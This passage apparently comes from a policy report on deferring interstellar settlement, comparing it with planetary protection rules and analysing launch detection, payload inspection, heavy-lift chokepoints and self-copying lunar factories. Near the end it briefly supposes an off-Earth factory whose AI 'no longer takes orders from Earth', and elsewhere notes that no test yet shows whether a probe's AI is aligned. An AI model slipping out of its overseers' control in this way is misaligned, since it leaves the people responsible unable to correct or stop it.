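The engineers may well have been right, since they expected to be under the limit on living organisms by a factor of more than 16,000. But the agency that made the decision also wanted to fly the mission. A deferral that let each government judge its own probes would have the same weakness, and the temptations would be much stronger.

### Undeclared passengers on Beresheet

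In February 2019 a SpaceX rocket launched Beresheet, a lunar lander built by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL. It crashed on the Moon that April. The lander carried a small archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American group. The foundation had added thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. Its founder had not told SpaceIL or the government reviewers about the tardigrades, and revealed them only after the crash.

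The tardigrades probably did no biological harm, because they can't feed or reproduce on the Moon. COSPAR sets no limit on microbes for lunar missions, so an honest declaration might well have been enough. The checks failed because everyone responsible for them relied on a list that one contributor had left incomplete. Agencies have more to lose from concealment, because they have reputations to protect and expect to fly again. A small private group that wants to do one memorable thing may not care about either.

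The FAA's disclosure rule alone wouldn't catch somebody willing to lie. A ten-gram seed for a civilization, if one is possible, could travel as unnoticed as the tardigrades did, with much worse consequences. Someone would still have to build an engine that could send it to another star, though.

### Crewed missions and the changes of 2024 to 2026

Astronauts can't be sterilized with heat as spacecraft can. A human body carries tens of trillions of microbes, so a crew of four would bring roughly 10^14 of them to Mars. To keep the chance of contamination below 1 in 10,000, the product of the other factors in the calculation would have to be less than 10^−18. Even if each microbe had only a 10^−10 chance of growing, no more than one in 100 million could reach the surface alive. Most human microbes live in the gut and would do much worse on Mars than a hardy spore, so the requirement is looser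 than this, but nobody knows by how much.

COSPAR accepts that a crew can't do all its work inside sealed systems, but it insists that nobody should relax the goals of planetary protection to accommodate people. It offers principles for crews, such as sending robots to survey a site first, but no numerical limit. In a presentation to COSPAR, NASA (2026) gave its Moon-to-Mars programme top priority. A committee of the National Academies (2025) took up a report that called a change of policy urgent and suggested setting aside "human exploration zones". SpaceX wants to build a city on Mars, which gives it much less reason than a team of biologists to keep the planet pristine.

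The 2024 revision of the COSPAR policy reorganised the text and clarified its wording but, according to ESA's *New Restructured COSPAR Policy on Planetary Protection Recently Published*, did not change the substance of the guidelines. The 2026 version extended protection to more icy worlds. It puts missions to all of them in the stricter categories unless a team can show a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of its craft will reach an environment warm enough for Earth life within 1,000 years.

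NASA is moving towards more flexible rules for Mars. In August 2026 it announced a panel of outside experts to re-examine its assumptions about contamination. In late September, before the panel had finished, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman issued a directive calling for detailed limits on microbes to be replaced with models of the risk. Blizovsky reports that the starting point is a chance of contamination no higher than 1 in 10,000 per mission. Missions that look for life keep their present requirements, and recommendations for carrying out the change are due by December. Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that COSPAR's panel endorsed its own proposed update for Mars on 29 September.

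The 1-in-10,000 figure doesn't seem to be a weakening of the standard, since it dates from 1964. But which missions it permits depends on the model's assumptions. In the worked example, lowering the probability of growth (Pg) from 10^−8 to 10^−10 lets a lander pass without heat sterilization. COSPAR moved away from this method in 1984 because people could not agree on such numbers. NASA now has far more data about Mars, so its estimates may be better, but whoever chooses the assumptions will largely decide which missions can fly.

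Schulze-Makuch and Fairén would go further and drop most sterilisation. They argue that if Earth life can't survive on Mars, it can't contaminate any life there, and if it can survive, it is already there. Big Think reports that they would rather spend the money on another low-budget mission. Their argument is a good reason not to worry that microbes will overrun the planet, but a weaker reason to stop cleaning instruments, because even dead microbes can produce a false discovery. Someone could similarly argue that restraint by one country in settling space achieves nothing if probes are going to spread across the galaxy anyway. That argument depends on other countries being certain to go, just as the argument about Mars depends on Earth life having already arrived.

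### Comparing it with a settlement deferral

Planetary protection burdens roughly the same people it benefits, since anyone who breaks the rules by flying a dirty lander risks ruining the discovery the mission was meant to make. A settlement deferral would burden the few states and companies able to launch, while most of the benefit would go to other countries and later generations, and anyone who broke it might gain a star system. This difference matters most because it makes the long record of voluntary compliance with planetary protection weak evidence that anyone would comply with a deferral.

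Both rules address a risk that nobody can measure directly. Planetary protection uses spore counts as a crude proxy. The National Academies note that growing microbes in a laboratory can miss up to 99% of those present, but the limit is usable because different laboratories can count in the same way. Checking whether a craft can brake or manufacture anything would be similarly practical, but it wouldn't show whether the craft's AI is aligned, and no test for alignment is yet as simple as a spore count.

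Settlement also requires a stricter limit on the risk per mission. A 1-in-10,000 risk is tolerable for a few dozen Mars landers, but not for settling ten billion star systems, any one of which could set off a galactic catastrophe.

Planetary protection rules allow a contaminated lander to launch once it has been cleaned. Under a deferral, no equivalent treatment exists for a settlement probe, so its owner can only wait. The closest proposal is Forethought's nightwatchman, an AI that travels with each probe and enforces a narrow code. If engineers could build one and prove that it worked, a deferral could become a rule much like planetary protection, allowing anyone who meets a standard to launch. Until then, a deferral is a ban, and planetary protection provides little evidence about how well governments tolerate bans.

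The costs differ just as much. Planetary protection costs most missions about 1% of their budget, yet it has faced demands for relief since 1967. A deferral would stop a settlement mission entirely, and its owners would lose whatever they hoped to gain. That loss is close to zero for now, but the strain over planetary protection for crewed Mars missions suggests that an early agreement may weaken as the restricted activity becomes practical.

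Several features of planetary protection would still be worth copying. A deferral could sort interstellar missions into categories, with light requirements for a flyby craft that can't stop and a ban on anything that can build copies of itself. As with missions to icy worlds, the strict category could apply unless the mission's owner proves that a milder one fits. A scientific panel with members from rival countries could update the technical tests without renegotiating the treaty. National licensing rules would make those tests binding on companies. The Mars 2020 dispute suggests that the officials who apply the tests shouldn't work for the agency that wants to launch.

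Planetary protection's time limits illustrate two risks for a deferral of space settlement. In 1969 COSPAR expected the period of biological exploration to last 20 years, from 1968 to 1988. A rule with that expiry date would have lapsed before most Mars landings to date. COSPAR now counts 50 years from each launch, so the period never ends as long as missions continue. A deferral with a fixed end date could expire before anyone was ready, and one that kept restarting could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

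## How settlement launches could be detected

Planetary protection relies on what space agencies report about their own craft. A deferral of space settlement couldn't rely on self-reporting, because anyone who wanted to break it would have a reason to lie. Outsiders' ability to detect a launch themselves depends largely on how much energy it takes.

### The energy in a launch

A craft of mass m moving at speed v carries ½mv² of energy, and slightly more than that at high speeds. For one tonne at a tenth of the speed of light, this is

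½ × 1,000 kg × (3 × 10^7 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10^17 joules

The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10^20 joules, so this one craft's kinetic energy would equal about 0.4% of a year's supply. At Voyager 1's speed of 17 km/s, the same tonne has about 1.4 × 10^11 joules, which is three million times less and about as much electricity as four American homes use in a year.

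The sender has to spend far more than the craft ends up with. Parkin (2018), in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, worked out the cheapest way for Breakthrough Starshot, where he was systems director, to push a 3.6-gram sail to a fifth of the speed of light with a laser on the ground. The sail ends up with 1.9 gigawatt-hours of energy, but the laser station uses 63, an efficiency of 2.9%. At that efficiency, sending a tonne at 0.1c would take about 14% of a year's world electricity. (*The Search for Technosignatures* reports that Starshot has since been discontinued.)

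| Craft | Energy it carries | What the sender has to run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne at 17 km/s | 1.4 × 10^11 J | An ordinary rocket, with help from the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn |
| 32 kg sail leaving the Solar System at about 80 km/s | 10^11 J | A 38 GW beam from an antenna 3.8 km wide |
| 3.6 g sail at 0.2c | 6.7 × 10^12 J | A 200 GW laser, 2.7 km wide, for eight minutes |
| 1 tonne sail at 0.11c | 5.5 × 10^17 J | A 65 GW laser with optics 1,000 km wide, for three years |
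| 20 g sail at 0.99c | 1.1 × 10^16 J | A 320,000 GW laser, about 120 km wide |

The 32 kg sail comes from *Starship Sails Propelled by Cost-Optimized Directed Energy* (2011). The other sails come from Parkin's paper, which also describes the one-tonne design that physicist Robert Forward published in 1984. The 32 kg sail has less kinetic energy than a tonne moving at Voyager's speed, yet its beam needs as much power as about 38 large nuclear reactors produce. A slow launch is therefore hard to notice only if it uses a rocket or another engine on board.

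### Building the probe and its launcher

Commercial satellites photograph objects less than half a metre across, so nobody could secretly build the 2.7 km array of telescopes in Parkin's station. The station would also need batteries storing 63 gigawatt-hours, about a fortieth of what he expected the world to buy in 2040, and lasers at a ten-thousandth of the 2018 price, which implies mass production. Suppliers and electricity companies would know about the project years before the first launch.

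Smaller laser stations are less obvious. Parkin (2022), in *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails*, found that a $610 million laser could push a 10 kg craft to a thousandth of the speed of light if it drew up to 5 GW directly from the grid. Many governments and some companies could afford such a laser, but the craft would take over 4,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

Satellite photographs can show that somebody is building a large laser, but not why. It might be meant to send science probes to Neptune, deflect asteroids or destroy satellites. Photographs also cannot show a probe being assembled indoors. A craft of a few hundred kilograms fits in the clean rooms that hundreds of universities and companies have, so outsiders would learn about it mainly from licence applications, parts orders and employees who talk.

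### Launch from Earth

Existing sensors cover the launch stage best. The United States keeps infrared satellites in high orbits to spot the heat of missile launches. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that these satellites tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014, including many unrelated to missiles. According to CSIS, they can scan wide areas and also focus on smaller events such as short-range missile launches. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* says their scanning sensor is three times as sensitive as the previous generation's. Lockheed Martin (2025) says the replacement satellites it builds will detect boosters that are dimmer and burn faster.

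The military doesn't publish how faint a launch its satellites can detect, but rocket weights give some idea. The smallest rocket ever to reach orbit, a Japanese SS-520 in 2018, weighed 2.6 tonnes and carried a 3 kg satellite. A Scud short-range missile weighs about 6 tonnes. If the satellites reliably detect missiles somewhat smaller than a Scud, they should detect nearly any launch that reaches orbit.

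American missile-warning satellites can't detect what a rocket is carrying. Their data also belongs to the military, and Russia and China have their own warning satellites, so a body policing a deferral would depend on rival armed forces for its best evidence. This hardly matters for ordinary space launches, because operators announce most of them and radar detects the objects they put in orbit.

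### Leaving Earth orbit

Ground-based radars routinely track objects down to about 10 cm across in low orbit. They are much less effective farther out because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. An echo from the Moon's distance is about 20 billion times weaker than one from the same object 1,000 km away. Telescopes work better at long range because they rely on sunlight, but *A Comprehensive Review on Cislunar Expansion and Space Domain Awareness* (2024) points out that they measure only two angles. One image gives a craft's direction but not its distance or speed, so observers need several images to work out where it is going.

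*Embedded State Estimation for Optimization of Cislunar Space Domain Awareness Constellation Design* (2024) explains that sensors on Earth, or on satellites out to 36,000 km, have difficulty detecting and tracking objects far beyond that height. It suggests putting sensors on the Moon or in orbits near it. Dong and Akan (2026), in *CisLunarSense*, propose using the radio link of the Lunar Gateway, a station designed to orbit the Moon, as a radar for debris. Nobody has built this radar, but they calculate that it would be about 4,000 times more sensitive than a comparable one on Earth.

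Asteroid surveys are the main backstop. How far away they can see a craft follows from the formula that astronomers use to convert an asteroid's brightness into its size:

r × Δ = 10^(m/5) × D × √p / 1329

Here D is the width of the object in kilometres, p is the fraction of sunlight it reflects, and m is the faintest magnitude the survey can detect (higher magnitudes are fainter). The object's distances from the Sun and from Earth are r and Δ, in multiples of the distance from Earth to the Sun. For a craft that reflects 14% of sunlight, the usual assumption for an asteroid, the limits are:

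| Width of craft | Lost from view by a typical survey (magnitude 21.5) | Lost from view by the Rubin Observatory in Chile (magnitude 24.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 84,000 km | 330,000 km |
| 1 m | 840,000 km | 3.3 million km |
| 10 m | 8 million km | 28 million km |

These are the best cases, with the craft directly opposite the Sun on a clear night and the telescope pointing the right way. At 17 km/s, a one-metre craft would stay within Rubin's range for a little over two days, and a ten-metre craft for 19 days. Rubin takes several nights to cover its part of the sky, so it could easily miss the smaller craft. Both would be out of range before they reached Mars, which never comes closer to Earth than about 55 million km.

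Engine exhaust doesn't help much with detection either. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) notes that today's spacecraft run their engines for only a very small part of a mission, so an observer has to be watching at the right time to see the exhaust.

### The asteroid that was a car

Astronomy's *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (2025) reports that the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's official list of asteroids, mistook Elon Musk's Tesla Roadster for an asteroid. The car was still attached to the upper stage of the Falcon Heavy that had launched it in February 2018. The center announced the object as 2018 CN41 on 2 January 2025 and deleted it less than 17 hours later. Its orbit brought it within 240,000 km of Earth, closer than the Moon.

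A Turkish amateur had found it with software he wrote to search the center's public archive. Several professional surveys had photographed the car, but nobody had linked the images to work out an orbit. After the announcement, he noticed the path looked like a spacecraft's route to Mars and asked on a mailing list whether anyone recognised it. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who keeps a catalogue of everything people have put in space, quickly recognised it.

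The Minor Planet Center had correctly labelled the same object as artificial in 2018. When it was reported again, a program that compares new sightings with known satellites failed to find a match. Human reviewers also missed it, partly because it orbits the Sun rather than Earth and because the test flight had no destination, so its orbit didn't match any known mission. The Roadster's orbit was already in a public NASA database.

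Similar mistakes are common. The center has also listed Europe's Rosetta probe, NASA's Lucy and what was probably a rocket stage from 1966 as asteroids. *Infrequent visitors of the Kozai kind* (2015) adds the Gaia telescope and Japan's Hayabusa 2, which astronomers had observed only six times after its supposed discovery. *Towards Efficient Detection of Small Near-Earth Asteroids Using the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2019) estimates that about half of the real moving objects found by one search program were artificial.

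People also mistake asteroids for spacecraft. In 2025 Abraham Loeb and Richard Cloete argued that the asteroid 2005 VL1 was Venera-2, a lost Soviet probe. McDowell (2025), in *2005 VL1 is not Venera-2*, traced both orbits back to 1965. The probe's orbit was tilted by about 4 degrees and the asteroid's by only 0.3, and the asteroid was nowhere near Venus when the probe flew past it.

McDowell's catalogue lists 345 artificial objects circling the Sun and 10 leaving the Solar System. Nobody has tracked most of the 345 for years. Operators in deep space don't have to file a flight plan, and some prefer secrecy. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, at first planned to keep its probe's target asteroid secret in case competitors got there first, and named the asteroid only after astronomers objected.

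Telescopes detected the Roadster, but the record-keeping failed. That is fairly encouraging for a deferral, because records are much cheaper than telescopes. If every operator had to publish its craft's path, as the American Astronomical Society urged in 2024, astronomers could match the objects they saw to known craft and investigate the rest. A small craft that no survey had photographed would still go undetected.

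### Leaving from an asteroid

Off-Earth bases would be much harder to monitor. No early-warning satellite covers the asteroid belt, and a launch there doesn't need a powerful rocket, because the escape speed of an asteroid 1 km wide is about half a metre per second, slower than a walk. A one-tonne craft could then leave the Solar System with an ion engine, which produces a weak thrust for a long time. With an exhaust speed of 30 km/s, the engine would need only about 10 kW for a year, far too little for anyone to see from Earth.

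Telescopes would have a better chance of spotting the factory that built the craft, because nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. An asteroid 2.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth receives about 218 watts of sunlight per square metre, so a nuclear-powered factory using 1 GW on an asteroid 100 m wide there would give off as much heat as a natural asteroid 2.4 km wide. Infrared telescopes would show that the asteroid was far too warm for its size. If the factory ran on solar panels, they would cover about 18 square kilometres and reflect sunlight.

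A new factory would be much harder to notice. One that used 1 MW would add only 0.6% to the heat given off by an asteroid 1 km wide. If it doubled in size every six months, it would reach 1 GW in about five years, and astronomers would probably notice it only towards the end of that time, if they were looking. NASA is building an infrared telescope called NEO Surveyor, but it is designed to find asteroids that might hit Earth.

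The outer Solar System would be a better hiding place. *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond* (2011) calculates that existing telescopes could see a city-sized area in the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune, if it were lit as brightly as cities on Earth. But robots can work in the dark, and *Finding the UV-Visible Path Forward* (2016), a planning document for future telescopes, expected that even a 10 m space telescope would find Kuiper belt objects only if they were about 1 km or more across.

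### Engines and craft between the stars

Most published work on spotting starships is about aliens, but the physics is the same for ships that people launch. The engineer Robert Zubrin did the best-known calculation in 1995, and Centauri Dreams' *To Detect a Starship* (2012) goes through it. He imagined a ship of a million tonnes with a 1,500-terawatt engine. Gamma rays would be useless for detection, since a ship emitting 10,000 terawatts of them from a light-year away would send about seven photons a year through each square metre of detector. Visible light would work much better, since the Hubble telescope could see the exhaust of a 120,000-terawatt antimatter rocket from about 300 light-years. The exhaust's spectrum would lack hydrogen lines, which would distinguish it from a faint star.

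A one-tonne settlement probe, far smaller than Zubrin's ship but with the same acceleration and exhaust speed, would need an engine of about 1.5 GW running for nearly ten years. Rubin could detect it far beyond Neptune if all that power came out as light in a cone like the antimatter rocket's, and out to roughly the orbit of Uranus if 1% did. A departing probe's exhaust also points back towards the Sun, so observers on Earth would be well placed to see it. A one-tonne probe accelerating to 0.1c under its own power would therefore be visible for weeks or months, and possibly for years.

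*Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests that a ship driven by nuclear explosions might give off flashes of hard X-rays. American GPS satellites already carry sensors to detect nuclear explosions, and the 1963 test ban treaty forbids such explosions in space.

Beams are harder to see in flight because an observer has to be inside a narrow beam to notice it (Jackson and Benford 2020, *Novel Technosignatures*). Guillochon and Loeb (2015, *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems*) calculated that radio telescopes about 300 light-years away could detect microwaves spilling past a sail, though only for tens of seconds. A beam perfectly matched to its sail would spill nothing, but the cheapest design isn't perfectly matched. In Parkin's model, less than 20% of the laser's power reaches the sail by the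 end of the launch. Most of the spilled light continues in the direction of travel, so astronomers around another star could in principle see it, but astronomers on Earth could not.

Satellites crossing Parkin's beam in low orbit would be hit by a flash about 27 times as intense as sunlight. He assumes the station would schedule its launches around them. An operator trying to keep launches secret would have to either tell other satellite owners when to expect the beam or risk damaging their satellites.

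Once the engine or beam stops, a small probe is practically invisible. A craft moving away also looks dimmer because its motion stretches and weakens the light it gives off. It loses about a third of its brightness at 0.1c and looks about 40,000 times dimmer at 0.99c. *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers* (Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada, 2012) suggests looking for reflected light with shifted colours. A sail leaving the Sun at 0.2c would make the wavelengths of reflected sunlight 50% longer, which no natural object in the Solar System does, but only a very large sail would reflect enough light to measure.

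Braking might produce a stronger signal. A magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging a magnetic field through thin gas, gives off radio waves. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) reports Zubrin's estimate that an antenna 6 km wide in space could detect a million-tonne fusion ship braking 400 light-years away. The range falls tenfold for each hundredfold cut in mass, so it would be only 0.4 light-years for a one-tonne probe. A reader of that article commented that the solar wind would block these low-frequency waves before they reached Earth. In any case, a probe braking at Proxima would have arrived before anyone detected its signal.

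### Are the hidden launches the harmless ones?

If faster launches take more energy and that energy is visible, the hardest launches to detect should be the slow ones, which a later, faster craft could overtake. A deferral could then rely on detecting launches too fast to overtake.

The evidence mostly supports this for probes sent from Earth, at least while most industry is there. Even a small probe needs a large launcher. A ten-gram seed at 0.1c would carry more than a gigawatt-hour of kinetic energy and need a laser station much like Starshot's. Parkin estimates that a station able to reach 0.99c would cost about $11 trillion, 1,400 times as much as his basic design, and its laser would need about 16 times as much power as humanity now uses.

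Any warning would have to come from the construction of the launch station, because Parkin's launch to 0.2c takes only nine minutes. Once the station is built, its owner could send many probes before other governments had finished discussing the first.

The claim that slow launches are recoverable also depends on someone detecting them. If surveys missed a one-metre craft in its first few days, nobody would send a faster one after it. People would still have tens of thousands of years to protect a particular star by getting there first, but doing this for every nearby star would mean starting the settlement that the deferral was meant to postpone.

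The most serious exception is a small payload that stays in the Solar System, landing on an asteroid or a distant moon and building a factory from local material. The trip needs no more speed than an ordinary science mission, so its energy use would not stand out. The risk depends heavily on how light such a starter factory could be. The factory might grow for years before its heat made it detectable, and by then it could be large enough to build a laser station far from anyone who might interfere. A detection system should therefore watch for unexplained craft heading for asteroids at least as closely as for starships.

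### Finding out what a craft is for

Radar can track a craft leaving Earth and give some indication of its size, but this is often not enough to tell whether the craft is meant for exploration or settlement. A probe on course to fly past a star at high speed probably isn't meant to settle there, unless it carries a way to slow down. Within the Solar System, the path gives very little information, because a craft collecting rock samples and one carrying equipment that would grow into a factory would both match speeds with an asteroid and land on it. Observers could tell them apart only after landing, once the sampling craft had left or the other had begun to build.

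Inspectors therefore have to look inside a craft before launch. Testing what a craft can do works well for interstellar probes, because a probe travelling at 0.1c must lose 4.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy per tonne to stop at its destination. If it brakes with a fusion engine whose exhaust also moves at 0.1c, about 63% of its mass on arrival would have to be fuel. Inspectors would find it hard to overlook that much fuel, or the large loop of a magnetic sail if the probe used one to brake instead.

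The test works much less well for craft bound for asteroids. Every lander carries brakes, and many carry drills, ovens and robotic arms for science. Inspectors would have to judge whether the equipment together could make its own replacement parts, which is a matter of degree on which honest engineers might disagree. Mining companies' craft would be the hardest to judge, because they are meant to process rock.

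Arms control offers some practical methods. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray large containers as they left, to check for banned missiles without seeing every detail of the permitted ones. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed an international inspectorate to examine payloads before launch and make sure none were weapons, but governments never created it. Inspectors verifying a deferral of settlement could examine a craft, seal it and watch it until lift-off. Governments would refuse to let inspectors examine their spy satellites, so a workable rule might exempt craft that stay in Earth orbit and treat any unannounced departure from orbit as a violation.

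X-rays can't show what a craft's software will do. They would probably also miss a ten-gram seed inside a camera, a capsule of microbes, or hidden organisms like the tardigrades aboard Beresheet.

Inspectors would not yet have many craft to check. McDowell's 355 objects are what remains in deep space after more than 60 years of flights, an average of fewer than six a year, and some are empty rocket stages. Even counting craft that landed or crashed, a small team could examine every departure at today's rate, though traffic is rising quickly.

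A craft built on an asteroid would never pass through a launch site. But Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty already requires installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to be open to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Inspectors could use that right to visit a suspicious factory if they had a spacecraft that could reach it before the factory finished its first probe.

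## Heavy-lift launch capacity as a point of control

Pre-launch inspection works only if someone has the power to keep uninspected craft on the ground. Launch is a promising chokepoint because, until there are factories in space, every settlement project must begin on a rocket from Earth, and few organisations can build large ones.

### Who can lift how much

One American company, SpaceX, dominates orbital launch. Hot Air's *At the Moment, SpaceX IS the Space Launch Industry* (2026), an opinion blog post quoting industry figures, reports 165 flights of the company's Falcon 9 rocket in 2025 and projects about 20 fewer in 2026. The 2025 figure is about half of all orbital launches worldwide that year, including government ones. SpaceX's share of the tonnage is larger. A Falcon 9 that recovers its booster can carry up to 17.5 tonnes, so SpaceX lifted at most about 2,900 tonnes in 2025. China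 made roughly 90 launches, mostly on rockets that carry less than 10 tonnes, so its total was probably well under 1,000 tonnes. According to the venture capital firm a16z, only 14 organisations successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, four of them American and six Chinese.

SpaceX designed its next rocket, Starship, to reuse both stages. *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) reports that Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 of the company's Starlink communications satellites. *Starship Flight 14 launches new era for space industry* (Abou Zahr) reports that both stages had engine trouble on that flight, and puts Starship's payload at 100 to 150 tonnes. On 14 November Starship released more satellites, and its upper stage returned to the launch site, where the tower's mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX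 hasn't yet caught both stages on the same flight.

| Rocket | Country | Tonnes to low Earth orbit | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | United States | 100–150 | Reaching orbit, with SpaceX's own satellites |
| Space Launch System | United States | about 95 | Flies rarely, for NASA's Moon programme |
| New Glenn | United States | about 45 | Delayed by an explosion on its pad |
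| Vulcan | United States | about 27 | Failed on 15 November |
| Falcon 9 | United States | 17.5 with booster recovery | Flying often, but SpaceX plans to retire it |
| Ariane 6 | Europe | about 22 | Flying |
| Long March 5 | China | about 25 | Flying |
| Long March 10 | China | about 70 | In development for a crewed Moon landing by 2030 |
| Long March 9 | China | about 150 | First flight likely between 2030 and 2033 |

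People usually call a rocket heavy-lift if it can put more than about 20 tonnes into low orbit. A rule with that threshold would not cover the Falcon 9 in its normal reusable form, although that rocket carried most of the world's cargo to orbit in 2025.

Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity once Starship is flying. Reaching that share depends on how often Starship flies. If other countries together launch 1,000 tonnes a year, the United States would need to launch 99,000 tonnes, which is 990 Starship flights at 100 tonnes each, or nearly three a day. At 100 flights a year, its share would be about 91%. SpaceX is aiming for several flights a day, but no large rocket has come near that rate, and Chinese capacity would also have to stay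 small.

### What a gatekeeper could control

Before a rocket launches, a gatekeeper could refuse a licence, inspect the payload, limit how many rockets get built, or control the propellant and the launch pads.

Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, writes that SpaceX has reportedly stopped booking new commercial launches on Falcon rockets, and that no rival can replace them soon. Neutron and Terran R, two American rockets that might have done so, have not flown yet. The satellite operator Telesat, which has 11 Falcon 9 launches reserved, has told other companies that it will not share them, and Amazon has slowed its satellite production because few of the rockets it booked are ready. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* attributes the lack of new competitors partly to the capital needed to develop a rocket. An ordinary company that was refused a launch would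 therefore probably have to wait years for an alternative, while a government with its own rockets would not.

Production limits suit disposable rockets best. China needs a new Long March 5 for every flight, so inspectors who count the rockets leaving the factory can work out the maximum number of flights. With reusable rockets, inspectors would have to count launches instead, because ten Starships that each flew 100 times a year would make a thousand flights.

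Measuring propellant use is one way to check that count. A full Starship and its booster hold about 5,000 tonnes of liquid methane and oxygen, or roughly 250 road tankers' worth. A site with several launches a day would need its own gas supply and oxygen plant, and meters on both would reveal undeclared flights. SpaceX plans a site like this in Louisiana, with its own propellant and power plants. It wants to start construction in 2027 and perhaps launch in 2029.

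Launch pads are the easiest thing to watch because they are large and fixed. They are also slow to replace, so a gatekeeper that closed a pad could ground any rocket that has only one, just as the explosion at New Glenn's pad grounded that rocket for a time.

Payload checks matter most because the other controls limit only how much a country launches, not what. Checking today's Starship would be simple, since it releases cargo through a slot that suits only Starlink satellites. Dreier notes that most military and NASA craft don't fit. A seed factory wouldn't fit either, so SpaceX would have to change the vehicle to launch one, and inspectors could see the change. That safeguard will probably be temporary, since SpaceX has a contract to land astronauts on the Moon for NASA, and any base there will need varied cargo. With three launches a day, inspectors would have to clear about 300 tonnes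 of cargo daily. They could seal standard satellites where they are built and spend their time on other cargo.

### How many flights a starter factory needs

In 1980 a NASA study team designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. Its seed, the equipment that has to come from Earth, weighed 100 tonnes and would have built a second factory in about a year. Metzger and colleagues published a lighter plan in 2013. Their seed would start as crude machines that couldn't copy themselves and that people on Earth would operate by remote control. Each generation would build a better one until the industry could run itself. They calculated that 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years could grow into 156 tonnes of self-sustaining industry, and that landing 41 tonnes could produce as much as 40,000 tonnes.

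Landing cargo on the Moon takes much more mass in Earth orbit, most of it fuel. A craft going from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface has to change speed by about 5.9 km/s in total. With a methane engine whose exhaust moves at 3.7 km/s, the rocket equation gives:

mass in orbit = mass landed × e^(5.9/3.7) ≈ 4.9 × mass landed

Suppose the empty lander weighs a third as much as its cargo. Each tonne of cargo then needs about 6.6 tonnes in orbit:

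| Seed | Cargo landed | Mass in Earth orbit | Starship flights at 100 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA study, 1980 | 100 t | about 660 t | 7 |
| Metzger and colleagues, larger | 41 t | about 270 t | 3 |
| Metzger and colleagues, smaller | 12 t | about 80 t | 1 |

If Starship itself landed with the 100-tonne seed, the mission would take closer to nine flights, because the empty upper stage weighs about 100 tonnes. Either way, SpaceX would have to transfer fuel between craft in orbit. At three launches a day, nine flights would take about three days.

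A 99% share doesn't give the United States control, because the other 1% would still be about 1,000 tonnes a year, enough for the 1980 seed or for a dozen of Metzger's smaller ones. China doesn't need the Long March 9 to deliver a 12-tonne seed. Its Long March 5 has already sent craft of about 8 tonnes to the Moon, each of which could land roughly 2 tonnes of cargo, so six flights could be enough. An asteroid might be easier still if someone could adapt the factory to asteroid rock, since landing on one takes hardly any fuel. With an ion engine, delivering 12 tonnes there could take about 20 tonnes in low orbit, or two Falcon 9 loads.

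A limit on tonnage wouldn't work. Any crewed Moon base will need far more than 12 tonnes of equipment, so a limit low enough to stop the smallest seed would also stop the bases that the United States and China are planning.

This assumes that the factories would work, and nobody has built one. Metzger and colleagues said their model needed further analysis, and Charles Stross's point that modern industry depends on the work of a huge number of people is a reason to think that 12 tonnes is far too light. A 1,000-tonne seed would take about 66 Starship flights, which would be hard to disguise. But these designs predate any AI that could run a factory, and better robots should make the seed lighter. Launch control is therefore strongest now, while nobody can build a seed, and will weaken as the AI that makes a deferral necessary improves.

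### When Earth loses control

Landing the first seed wouldn't end Earth's influence at once. Hein and Baxter's point that computer hardware is hard to make on site applies to the Moon too, and the 1980 team expected some parts to keep coming from Earth. Suppose a factory grows from 100 tonnes to 100,000 tonnes. The imports it needs along the way depend on what share of each new machine has to come from Earth:

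| Share that must come from Earth | Imports landed on the Moon | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 5,000 t | about 330 |
| 1% | about 1,000 t | about 66 |
| 0.1% | about 100 t | about 7 |

At 5%, a gatekeeper could halt the factory by refusing cargo, but at 0.1%, the owner could land everything the factory would ever need in a single campaign and then ignore the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper can therefore lose control before the factory is fully self-sufficient, as soon as the owner has stockpiled enough parts.

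Those last imports would probably be computer chips and sensors, which are light but very hard to make. Whoever controls chip production would have influence over the factory for longer than whoever controls rockets. The AI agreement in *AI 2040*, which tracks nearly all AI chips, might therefore restrain industry on the Moon after launch controls stopped working.

A gatekeeper could also pressure the factory's owner, because a company with staff, bank accounts and customers on Earth can't easily defy a government. This works less well if the owner is a powerful government, and not at all if the factory's AI no longer takes orders from Earth.

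Once an off-Earth factory can build complete spacecraft, control of Earth's launch pads no longer matters. Leaving the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that leaving Earth does, and the Moon has no air, so an electric track could launch cargo into space without a rocket. An interceptor built to hit rockets rising from Earth couldn't reach a probe that leaves from an asteroid.

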